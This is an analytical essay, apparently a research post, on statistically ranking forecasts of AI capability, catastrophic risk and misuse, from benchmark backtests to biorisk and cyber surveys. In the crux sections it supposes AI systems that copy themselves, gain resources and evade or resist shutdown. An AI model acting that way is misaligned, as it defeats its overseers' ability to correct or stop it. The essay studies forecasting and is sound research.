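This happens because removing one of n outcomes typically moves the average by about σ/n, while drawing a fresh sample would move it by about σ/√n. With 12 outcomes, a fresh sample would move it about 3.5 times as much. Even removing a tenth of the outcomes moves the average only about a third as much as a fresh sample would. The jackknife, a standard way of estimating uncertainty from such removals, corrects for this by scaling the changes up, but Epoch AI's rule counts reversals without this correction.

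In the simplified version, a single removal can never reverse a statistically significant lead. A removal can reverse the lead only if the removed differential is at least as large as the total lead S. The standard deviation of the n differentials is then at least S/√n, so the t-statistic is at most 1. Any curve that enters this way would therefore also survive an ordinary pairwise test against the leader, as would many curves that fail to enter.

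This lowers coverage. Suppose two curves are equally good and their loss differentials are independent and normally distributed. The simplified rule keeps both curves only about 39% of the time with 12 outcomes, and only about 14% of the time with 100 outcomes, when a curve needs five reversals to enter. A 90% MCS should keep both at least 90% of the time, apart from the small-sample problems described earlier. Epoch AI's actual rule is probably more lenient if removing an observation also changes the fitted curves, but it does not guarantee a chosen level of coverage.

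| | Epoch AI's best-performing set | Model confidence set |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | none | all remaining curves have the same expected loss |
| Reason to keep a curve | it beats the leader in at least 5% of altered datasets | the tests have not shown it to be worse |
| Error control | none; the 5% is a share of altered datasets | limits the chance of removing a best curve to α |
| Several candidates | no adjustment | one joint test in each round |
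| Dependence over time | removes blocks from daily data, single observations otherwise | resamples blocks of neighboring outcomes |
| Coverage | unknown | at least 1 − α with enough suitable data |

So a curve's inclusion in Epoch AI's set is fairly good evidence that the data can't separate it from the leading curve. Exclusion is much weaker evidence that a curve is worse.

### What a formal set would require

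Turning the same backtest into an MCS would take several changes.

1. Choose one measure, one version of the data and one way of averaging errors before seeing the results. Epoch AI scored releases in two ways in the first two versions, which makes six combinations for each measure and 24 altogether. An MCS for each would give 24 sets with no overall guarantee.
2. Save every curve's loss at every forecast date, not just the average errors.
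3. Replace the expanding window with a rolling one of fixed length, because the curves are nested: the straight line is a special or limiting case of all seven others.
4. Decide what to do when two forecasts are identical. Epoch AI does not let the quadratic bend downward, so whenever the training data bend that way, its best fit is the straight line and the loss differential is exactly zero.
5. Resample in blocks long enough to preserve the overlap between forecasts.

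The last requirement is the hardest to meet. *Expert System for Bitcoin Forecasting* (2025) applied an MCS to forecasts 70 steps ahead and used a block length of 70, because errors were expected to stay correlated for up to 69 steps. By the same reasoning, daily forecasts six months ahead need blocks of about 180 days. The time horizon had only four and a half such blocks between January 2024 and the study's publication, and WeirdML had two and a half. With so few blocks, a small set would not be believable.

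Other fields can pool more series. *Interpretable models for forecasting high-dimensional functional time series* (2026) ran a model confidence set (MCS) procedure on ten expanding windows for 47 Japanese prefectures and counted the prefectures in which each method stayed in the set. Prefectures in one country have a lot in common, but 47 series still provide more evidence for comparing methods than four measures of AI progress, three of which responded to the same innovation.

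*Cross-Validation with Confidence* (Lei, 2017) also offers a formal way to choose which candidates to keep based on their validation errors. It tests for each candidate the hypothesis that no other has a lower expected loss, and keeps those with a p-value above α. Replacing the 5% rule with this test would control the error rate, but the theory assumes independent observations, which successive AI releases are not. A later extension, *Black-Box Model Confidence Sets Using Cross-Validation* (2022), is also limited when candidates are similar, because its guarantee excludes cases where two models both approach the truth at the usual rate. A line and a quadratic do this when the trend is straight.

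### No published set for AI forecasts

Nobody appears to have published a formal model confidence set for forecasts of AI capability or misuse. Recent applications are mostly in finance and economics, where data are plentiful. For example, *Realized Tail-Risk Conditional Autoregressive Expectile Models* (2026) compares forecasts of extreme financial losses on a daily series, using the range statistic and 5,000 bootstrap samples. The theory needed for an AI application already exists. *Locally minimax optimal confidence sets for the best model* (2025) traces the underlying statistical problem, finding which of several averages is the smallest, back to at least 1954.

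Studies of AI progress use less formal comparisons. Ge and colleagues did not attempt a backtest because they had too few systems. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used three models to forecast deepfake incidents, with projections of 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 a month. The study used AIC to choose among eight versions of one model, but reported all three projections and recommended planning for several scenarios.

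Researchers can compare AI systems with formal error control. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) treats two systems as reliably ranked only if a confidence interval for the difference in their accuracy excludes zero, with a Bonferroni correction across all pairs. This method could rank seven systems that all scored below 1% on a mathematics benchmark. Researchers can run an AI system on the same questions as often as their budget allows, but they can check a forecast of the best score in January 2026 against only one outcome.

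### A forecast that carried one method forward

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues took the more common approach of comparing several methods and then using one. They backtested six ways of predicting benchmark scores on 38 AI systems. One-step methods predict a score directly from an input such as the release date. Two-step methods first predict a general measure of capability and then convert it into a score. Both kinds calculate the score with an S-shaped curve, σ(ax + b), where x is the input or the capability measure.

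The best method had a root mean squared error of 0.082 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the second best had 0.095. Pimpale and colleagues went on to use the second-best method, which predicts a system's Chatbot Arena rating from its release date and then predicts benchmark scores from that rating. In Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two answers.

The backtest gave only modest support for choosing between the two. Their mean squared errors differ by 0.0023. If the loss differentials had a standard deviation of 0.01, detecting that gap with 80% power would take about 150 independent forecasts, so a model confidence set might well have kept both. The backtest also used benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, while the final forecasts were for agents that write code and use tools.

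The best-known of those forecasts was for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. Pimpale and colleagues expected the best agents to solve 87% of them by the beginning of 2026. They expected 54% from agents with low elicitation, where developers had made little effort to get the best performance out of them.

The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The nearest comparison for low elicitation is a leaderboard that gives every system only a command line. Claude Opus 4.5 was first at 76.8% in the results that Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, reported in February 2026. The forecasting method also covered Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, and RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks.

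| Forecast for January 2026 | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, best agents | 87% | 80.9% | 6 points too high |
| SWE-bench Verified, low elicitation | 54% | 76.8% | 23 points too low |
| Cybench, best agents | 66% | 89% | 23 points too low |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.13 | 0.40 too low |

The Cybench result is for Claude Opus 4.5 on 35 of the benchmark's 40 challenges and comes from *Cybench*, a summary of Anthropic's tests. If the system had failed the other five, it would still have scored 78%, well above the forecast. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it left out recent gains from giving AI systems more computing power per problem.

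### What one hit shows about the method

In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a US House subcommittee that the 87% forecast was "largely on point". He heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and was arguing that recent AI capabilities had followed a long-standing trend. Coming within about six points a year ahead is respectable, so extrapolating from release dates was not badly wrong for the best score on this benchmark.

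But the score had little room to rise, because OpenAI had already reported 71.7% for its o3 system and the maximum is 100%. A number picked at random between those two would have had about a 43% chance of being at least as close to the actual score as the method's forecast of 87%. A forecast of no improvement on o3 would have missed by 9 points, only 3 more than the method did.

The result also looks worse in log-odds, the scale on which the S-shaped curve is a straight line. Rising from o3's score to the forecast 87% would have taken a gain of 0.97, nearly twice the actual gain of 0.51. But the forecast looks better when scored by date. Anthropic reported 93% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, so the best score passed 87% only about three months late. The method had forecast 90% for around March.

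Other forecasts were too similar for this outcome to rank them with any confidence. The median in the survey that Epoch AI reviewed was 88%, and Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* shows a crowd forecast of 89.3% from 12 people. The statistical method came closest, but it beat the survey median by only one percentage point on one outcome. The AI 2027 scenario was bolder and did worse. It predicted 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

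The hit provides even less evidence that Pimpale and colleagues chose the right method from their six. If the other five would also have predicted something between 80% and 90%, the outcome supports them about equally. Publishing all six forecasts in advance would have let readers score each method on every benchmark, although three benchmarks in one year would still be far too few to eliminate most of them. It would also have shown whether the 23-point misses were specific to the chosen method or common to all six.

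The outcome itself is also in doubt. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently. Reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark. Many of the tests rejected correct solutions. If no system could pass the flawed problems, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and 80.9% would be close to perfect. But every leading system that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original solutions or problem descriptions from memory, which can raise scores. The net effect of these two errors on the 80.9% is unknown.

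Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives an AI system its tools and instructions. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, a major upgrade to its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026 raised scores significantly. Pimpale and colleagues had expected a 33-point gap between low elicitation and the best agents, but the results in the table are only 4 points apart. By September, Claude Opus 5 led Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) leaderboard at 97.0% using Mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple scaffold. The forecast for the best agents was close, but the forecast of their gain from elaborate scaffolds was wrong.

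## Whether past accuracy can rank forecasters of AI risk

There is no record of AI catastrophes to extrapolate from, so estimates of the risk depend heavily on judgement, and forecasters disagree enormously. One way to choose between them is to trust whoever has been more accurate so far. The largest test of whether that works is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022.

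### The tournament and its estimates

The tournament had 169 participants: 89 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate forecasts on mostly short-range political and economic questions, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, climate, disease or long-run risks in general. They forecast alone and then in teams, wrote out their reasons, and could earn money by persuading others. Hadshar gives the median estimates for AI in a summary written with the institute.

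| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts and superforecasters hardly changed their views over four months of discussion. The experts may not be typical of their fields. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out.

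The tournament's forecasts may also depend on the format of the question. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds ("1 in …") instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by about six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute thought the format affected the tournament's participants less, because they were more used to probabilities or already had views on the subject, but nobody had tested this.

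### What the first 38 questions showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that members of the public who answered the same questions scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant in accuracy, around the 3rd percentile. Among the tournament's own groups, the most accurate was only 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate, and the differences were not statistically significant. A model confidence set comparing superforecasters and experts would probably have kept both.

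Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
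| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters had expected the Olympiad gold in 2035 and the experts in 2030, so they were about ten and five years too late.

The experts, who gave the higher estimates of AI risk, did better than the superforecasters on all four questions. Their lead on the logarithmic score ranges from 0.77 to 1.32, with an average of 1.04. Treating the four leads as independent gives a t-statistic of about 7.5, which overstates the evidence because the four results are much closer to one observation than to four. The leads are so similar because the outcomes have a common cause, which is that AI improved faster than almost anyone expected. If it had improved slowly, the superforecasters would probably have done better on all four questions.

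The climate questions suggest another possible explanation for the experts' lead on AI, which is that specialists are generally optimistic about their own technology and so do better whenever progress is fast. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The climate experts were not the same people as the AI experts, but both groups expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which put them closer to the outcome on AI and further from it on climate.

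Two simple algorithms, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, also did at least as well as the individual forecasters. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, but the median did not clearly beat trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change requires no view about AI risk, so a good score on these questions doesn't require understanding the subject.

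### Does short-run skill carry over?

The institute also found that the more accurate participants did not view long-run risk differently. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was significant.

That rules out a strong relationship but not a modest one. With 169 people, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.21. Scores on 38 questions depend a lot on luck, which weakens any measured correlation. If luck accounted for half of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.21, so the study could easily have missed anything smaller.

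Even if the correlation had been strong, with the best short-run forecasters all giving low estimates of risk, we could conclude that low estimates are more likely to be right only by assuming that skill at predicting benchmark scores two years ahead helps people predict the fate of humanity 78 years ahead. There is decent evidence that skill carries over between short-run settings. According to Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a short test developed at the institute predicts more than 60% of the variation in forecasting performance elsewhere. Evidence for longer periods is scarce. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, points out that questions in the main superforecasting project stayed open for an average of 214 days. It also cites research by Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered these tournaments, on forecasts up to 25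 years ahead. In that research, experts still beat a simple extrapolation of base rates on some types of question, but they were much less accurate than on forecasts of two years or less.

Different things may also drive short-run and long-run forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when nobody will be able to check the forecast for decades. This is possible, but someone who believes that AI will be safe until it is far more capable than people, and very dangerous afterwards, would make the same forecasts without any bias.

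Even if short-run skill carried over to long-run questions, the tournament's groups were too close in accuracy for it to matter. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, so a random member of the first would beat a random member of the second about 55% of the time. If short-run and long-run accuracy had a correlation of 0.5, which is probably too high, that would fall to about 53% on long-run questions.

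### When rivals agree about the near term

Ranking forecasters also requires questions on which they disagree. If one forecaster gives an event a probability of p and another gives it q, the difference between their Brier scores is

(p − y)² − (q − y)² = (p − q)(p + q − 2y)

where y is the outcome, 1 or 0. When p equals q, this loss differential is exactly zero whatever happens, and a thousand more questions of the same kind would add a thousand more zeros.

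Forecasters who disagree only slightly are nearly as hard to rank. If q is the true probability, the second forecaster's expected lead is (p − q)², and the standard deviation of the differential is 2|p − q|√(q(1 − q)). For forecasts of 30% and 32%, the lead is 0.0004 and the standard deviation is 0.019, so detecting the lead with 80% power takes about 17,000 independent questions. For forecasts of 30% and 50%, it takes about 200.

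The tournament participants most and least concerned about AI often agreed about the near term. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement quotes the original report's finding of "surprisingly high levels of agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators" between the two groups. If their forecasts of those indicators were nearly the same, the outcomes can't show which group is right about 2100. The same problem arises with two growth curves that coincide for a year and then separate.

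The risk estimates themselves do not help rank the forecasters, even though they differ by large factors. The AI experts' estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 is 35 times the superforecasters', but the experts still give a 99.65% chance of no catastrophe, compared with the superforecasters' 99.99%. Reaching 2030 without a catastrophe would therefore favor the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.003, and reaching 2100 without one would favor them by a factor of 1.11. In the second case, a reader who began by thinking the two groups equally likely to be right would end up giving the superforecasters about a 53% chance of being right.

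The two groups did disagree about AI benchmarks, and the experts' forecasts were more accurate. This should raise confidence in the experts' view of the pace of progress, but the pace explains only part of the disagreement about risk. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 assuming that artificial general intelligence (AI that can fully replace human labor, or has equally profound effects) arrives by 2070. Hadshar reports that this assumption raised the superforecasters' median from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median went from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times. So even if the superforecasters accepted that such AI was coming, most of the disagreement would remain, and benchmark results cannot settle it.

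### The search for questions that would change minds

Rosenberg and colleagues tried to find better near-term questions. In April and May 2023, they ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. They recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers and others who knew the field well. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

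The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each side learned to summarize the other's arguments well. The skeptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Little of even this change came from the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously after GPT-4's release.

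The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, events that would change people's estimates if they happened, and collected forecasts on the best of them, nearly all to be settled by 2030. For each crux, participants gave the probability that it would happen and their estimate of the risk if it did. The estimate if it did not happen then follows, because the two must average out to the current one:

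P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(U | not C)

Suppose Alice puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that AI systems will copy themselves and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would raise her estimate to 28% if they did. To be consistent, she must lower it to 15.7% if they don't. Rosenberg and colleagues measured the value of such a question by how far the answer would move someone's estimate on average, using a logarithmic scale. Alice's question is a good one by their standards, but its value to her is only about 2% of the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

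The formula also limits how much skeptics can expect to change their minds. A skeptic whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently assign more than a 10% chance to seeing evidence that would raise it to 1%.

These are the median answers for four of the cruxes:

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: skeptics | Concerned: risk if yes / no | Skeptics: risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group concludes that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
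| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| The US government requires testing of AI before deployment | 80% | 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the rows don't average out exactly.)

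The METR question was expected to narrow the disagreement most. For the median pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would be expected to reduce the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5%. If METR did reach that conclusion, the median skeptic's estimate would rise tenfold but still be a small fraction of the concerned group's.

The question about testing has the largest disagreement in the table, so its answer will produce a large loss differential. The answer will show who was better at predicting US regulation, but the median participant on each side said it would not change their estimate of the risk. A question can help rank views of AI risk only if it divides the forecasters and bears on the reasons for their disagreement, and few of the candidate questions did both.

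For each group, the most informative question to be settled by 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. This may be reasonable, since trusted colleagues would presumably do so only because of new evidence. But those colleagues would face the same problem, because they would need evidence of their own.

Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask how people would respond to several cruxes at once. Ten questions that each closed 5% of the remaining gap would together close about 40% of the original gap, but ten of the actual cruxes would close less, because most were weaker than the METR question and many would tend to happen together. They also note that the two sides might interpret the same result differently. For example, when told that an AI system had resisted shutdown, a skeptic might imagine a technicality, while a concerned participant might imagine a system defying a government.

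Much of the dispute was about timing. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. For a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and very low well-being, the skeptics' median forecast was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the skeptics expected this by 2450.

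Those dates may be a better test than the risk estimates. The concerned group gives a probability of about 50% to humans still being in charge in 2045. If the skeptics consider that nearly certain, the outcome would favor them by almost two to one. Reaching 2100 without an existential catastrophe would favor the skeptics by only 1.25 to one (99.88% against 80%). But 2045 is still 19 years away. Most of the cruxes will be settled by 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute says it is an open question how much the results should affect anyone's trust in the estimates for 2100.

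### Scoring people on how well they predict each other

If outcomes arrive too late, a tournament can score something available immediately. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues for experimenting with new methods of this kind while still holding forecasters to account for short-term accuracy. Its reason is that long-run debates stall without a reliable way to weigh conflicting claims. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) include such "intersubjective" measures among five types of evidence for finding skilled forecasters when questions take years to resolve.

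The tournament used a version called reciprocal scoring for forecasts beyond 2030. Participants gave their own probability and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, scoring higher the closer those predictions were to the actual answers of each group. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects the others to aim for the truth, the best guess about their answers is the most accurate answer, so people have a reason to work out what is true. There is some evidence that people who predict others' answers well are also more accurate on short-range questions.

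Among both superforecasters and experts, people with higher reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of AI risk. The table compares each group's median estimate of the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 with the median for members whose reciprocal scores were in the top fifth.

| Group | Everyone | Top fifth by reciprocal score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% (16 people) |
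| AI experts | 3% | 0.24% (5 people) |

The superforecasters' higher reciprocal scores may not reflect better long-run accuracy, so they are not a strong argument for the skeptics. The comparison included only five experts. Hadshar also points out that the superforecasters were better than the experts at predicting superforecasters' answers, but no better at predicting experts' answers. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so they may know what the others think.

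The worried participants' low scores also have an ordinary explanation. Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated how high other people's long-run estimates would be. People tend to assume that others share their views, and this mistake lowers the reciprocal score of anyone far from the consensus, whether or not the consensus is right.

The argument that reciprocal scoring leads to the truth also depends on the truth being the easiest answer for everyone to agree on. For AI extinction by 2100, a familiar base rate or a well-known published estimate might be just as easy to agree on. On the Olympiad question, a participant who predicted the superforecasters' median date perfectly would have said 2035 and earned the best possible reciprocal score, even though that date was ten years too late.

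Reciprocal scoring judges forecasters against other people's opinions instead of the outcome. This solves the shortage of data, because every question can be scored at once, and a model confidence set based on these scores could be quite small. But it would contain the people who were best at predicting their peers, and only settled questions can show whether they are also better at predicting AI. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to compare participants' accuracy on questions for 2024, 2030 and 2050, and could test the reciprocal scores against the same answers.

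## Misuse forecasts when the outcome is rare or badly recorded

Forecasts of AI misuse are hard to score even after a long wait. Often there is no outcome to compare them with. Nobody can observe how many attacks would have happened without AI, or how risky the world would be with a capability that AI systems don't yet have. Many attacks go unnoticed, and victims conceal others. If the event is clear-cut but very rare, researchers can score the forecasts every year and still learn almost nothing about which is better.

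### A fivefold rise in a small risk

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published in July 2025, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The main question was how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments.

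The median participant expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The experts also expected precautions to help a great deal. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make a dangerous virus, their median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their systems against misuse and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

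A forecaster who puts the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% with the capability can consistently give the capability at most a 20% chance of arriving in time, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Once the capability arrives, that forecaster should move to 1.5% unless other news suggests a lower risk. But when Parry, Williams and colleagues later surveyed 77 forecasters about a slightly broader event in 2028, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the median was again 0.3%. The two panels had different members, so this doesn't show that anyone was inconsistent, but it does suggest that many informed people don't accept the fivefold increase. That makes 0.3% and 1.5% realistic rival forecasts.

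### How slowly quiet years add up

Suppose forecast L gives a 0.3% chance of such an epidemic every year and forecast H gives 1.5%. In a year without one, L had given 99.7% to what happened and H had given 98.5%. On the logarithmic score, L gains

ln(0.997/0.985) = 0.0121

For the record to favor L by 20 to 1, these gains must add up to ln 20, or about 3.0. That takes about 247 years without an epidemic.

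Even 247 years is optimistic, because if L is right, the chance of getting through them without an epidemic is only 48%. A single epidemic would favor H by five to one and cancel the evidence from about 133 years without one. Allowing for epidemics, the natural log of the odds favoring L would grow by an average of 0.0072 a year if L were right, and the odds would take about 410 years to reach 20 to 1.

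Even forecasts that disagree widely can take centuries to tell apart. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more. These figures differ by a factor of 200, but it would take 300 years without an event to favor the lower one by 20 to 1. The number of years needed to reach those odds depends on the difference between the two probabilities, not their ratio, and is roughly 3 divided by that difference.

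A model confidence set (MCS) can go badly wrong when the record contains no epidemics. L's Brier score is better than H's by 0.000216 in every quiet year, so the differences have a standard deviation of zero and the t-statistic cannot be calculated. Resampling doesn't help, because every resample also contains no epidemics.

The result is worse if the forecasts change slightly from year to year, because the standard error is then tiny but not zero, which makes the t-statistic huge. After ten quiet years, the test would eliminate H with high confidence, even though ten quiet years would have an 86% chance of occurring if H were right. The sequential method based on betting avoids this mistake because its guarantee does not depend on an estimated standard error, but it would need more than a century of quiet years to eliminate H.

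### Testing one part of the risk

The epidemic is too rare to be used to rank the forecasts, but estimates of its probability depend on claims that researchers can test sooner. One is that AI helps untrained people do difficult laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this claim with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The study randomly assigned them to use the internet alone or the internet and leading AI systems, and gave them eight weeks to complete a set of tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

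With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%. Hong and colleagues also found that people with AI generally got further through the steps of each task. In a pooled analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

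Parry and colleagues had collected forecasts of the success rates in advance.

| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This is far more informative than a quiet year. If each forecast is treated as every participant's independent chance of success, the result in the AI group favors a forecast of 16% over one of 40% by about 21 points on the logarithmic score. L would need about 1,700 quiet years to gain the same lead over H. However, the participants all shared a laboratory and a set of tasks, so a forecaster who misjudged the difficulty of the tasks would be wrong about every participant at once. For ranking forecasters, the trial is therefore closer to one outcome than to 77. The differences between the groups were also not statistically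 significant.

This ranking is also the reverse of the ranking on AI benchmarks in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The superforecasters expected less from AI both times, which made them less accurate on the benchmarks and more accurate here, so neither result is good evidence of greater skill.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. A forecaster who expected AI to help a lot would look right on these tasks and wrong in the laboratory. Which result is the better guide to the risk depends on whether would-be attackers mainly lack knowledge or practical skill, which neither study measured.

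The laboratory results had little effect on forecasts of the epidemic itself. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a future trial in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median forecaster put the risk at 0.7%.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates a much stronger effect. In its scenario, AI adds 10 percentage points to the share of science graduates who can make certain dangerous pathogens and also helps with planning. The annual probability that a lone attacker causes an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. Much of the disagreement seems to be about how often people with the necessary skills would attack, which a laboratory trial can't test. The two sets of forecasts also cover different events, since a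 laboratory accident would count as an outbreak in the survey by Parry and colleagues but not as an attack by a lone individual. Researchers would have to agree on a common event before scoring the forecasts against each other.

### Cyber risk models and their assumptions

Cyberattacks are much more common than epidemics, so forecasts of them should be easier to check. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the six-step method.

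1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack.
2. Break the risk in each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate these factors for attackers who get no significant help from AI. This is the baseline.
4. Choose benchmarks that indicate how much AI could help.
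5. Have experts estimate how each factor would change if AI could solve benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation, drawing values for all the factors many times to get a range for annual damage.

For the fifth step, nine cybersecurity experts took part in a Delphi study, in which people make estimates, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. The study covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on smaller companies, because even one scenario required 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates in the roles of five different cybersecurity experts, and a human expert checked them for implausible values.

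In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available in late 2025 increased the expected damage. The two exceptions, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, may be partly a product of the method. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline had, which can lower the average even if the best guess goes up. For quantities such as damage, the average is

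(a + 4m + b)/6

where a is the lowest value, m the most likely and b the highest. Suppose the baseline is 1, 2 and 20, for an average of 4.8. If a simulated expert gives 1.5, 2.2 and 3, the most likely value is 10% higher, but the average drops to 2.2.

In the ransomware scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound because the model multiplies the factors. If all three quantities were 70% lower, the total would be 37 times lower. The two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet, although they think the models can help with comparisons, such as which risks to address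 first.

Multiplying factors also means that two models can agree on total damage for very different reasons. These figures are invented:

| Factor | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 200 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 20 |
| Probability of success | 5% | 2.5% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| Annual damage | $50 million | $50 million |

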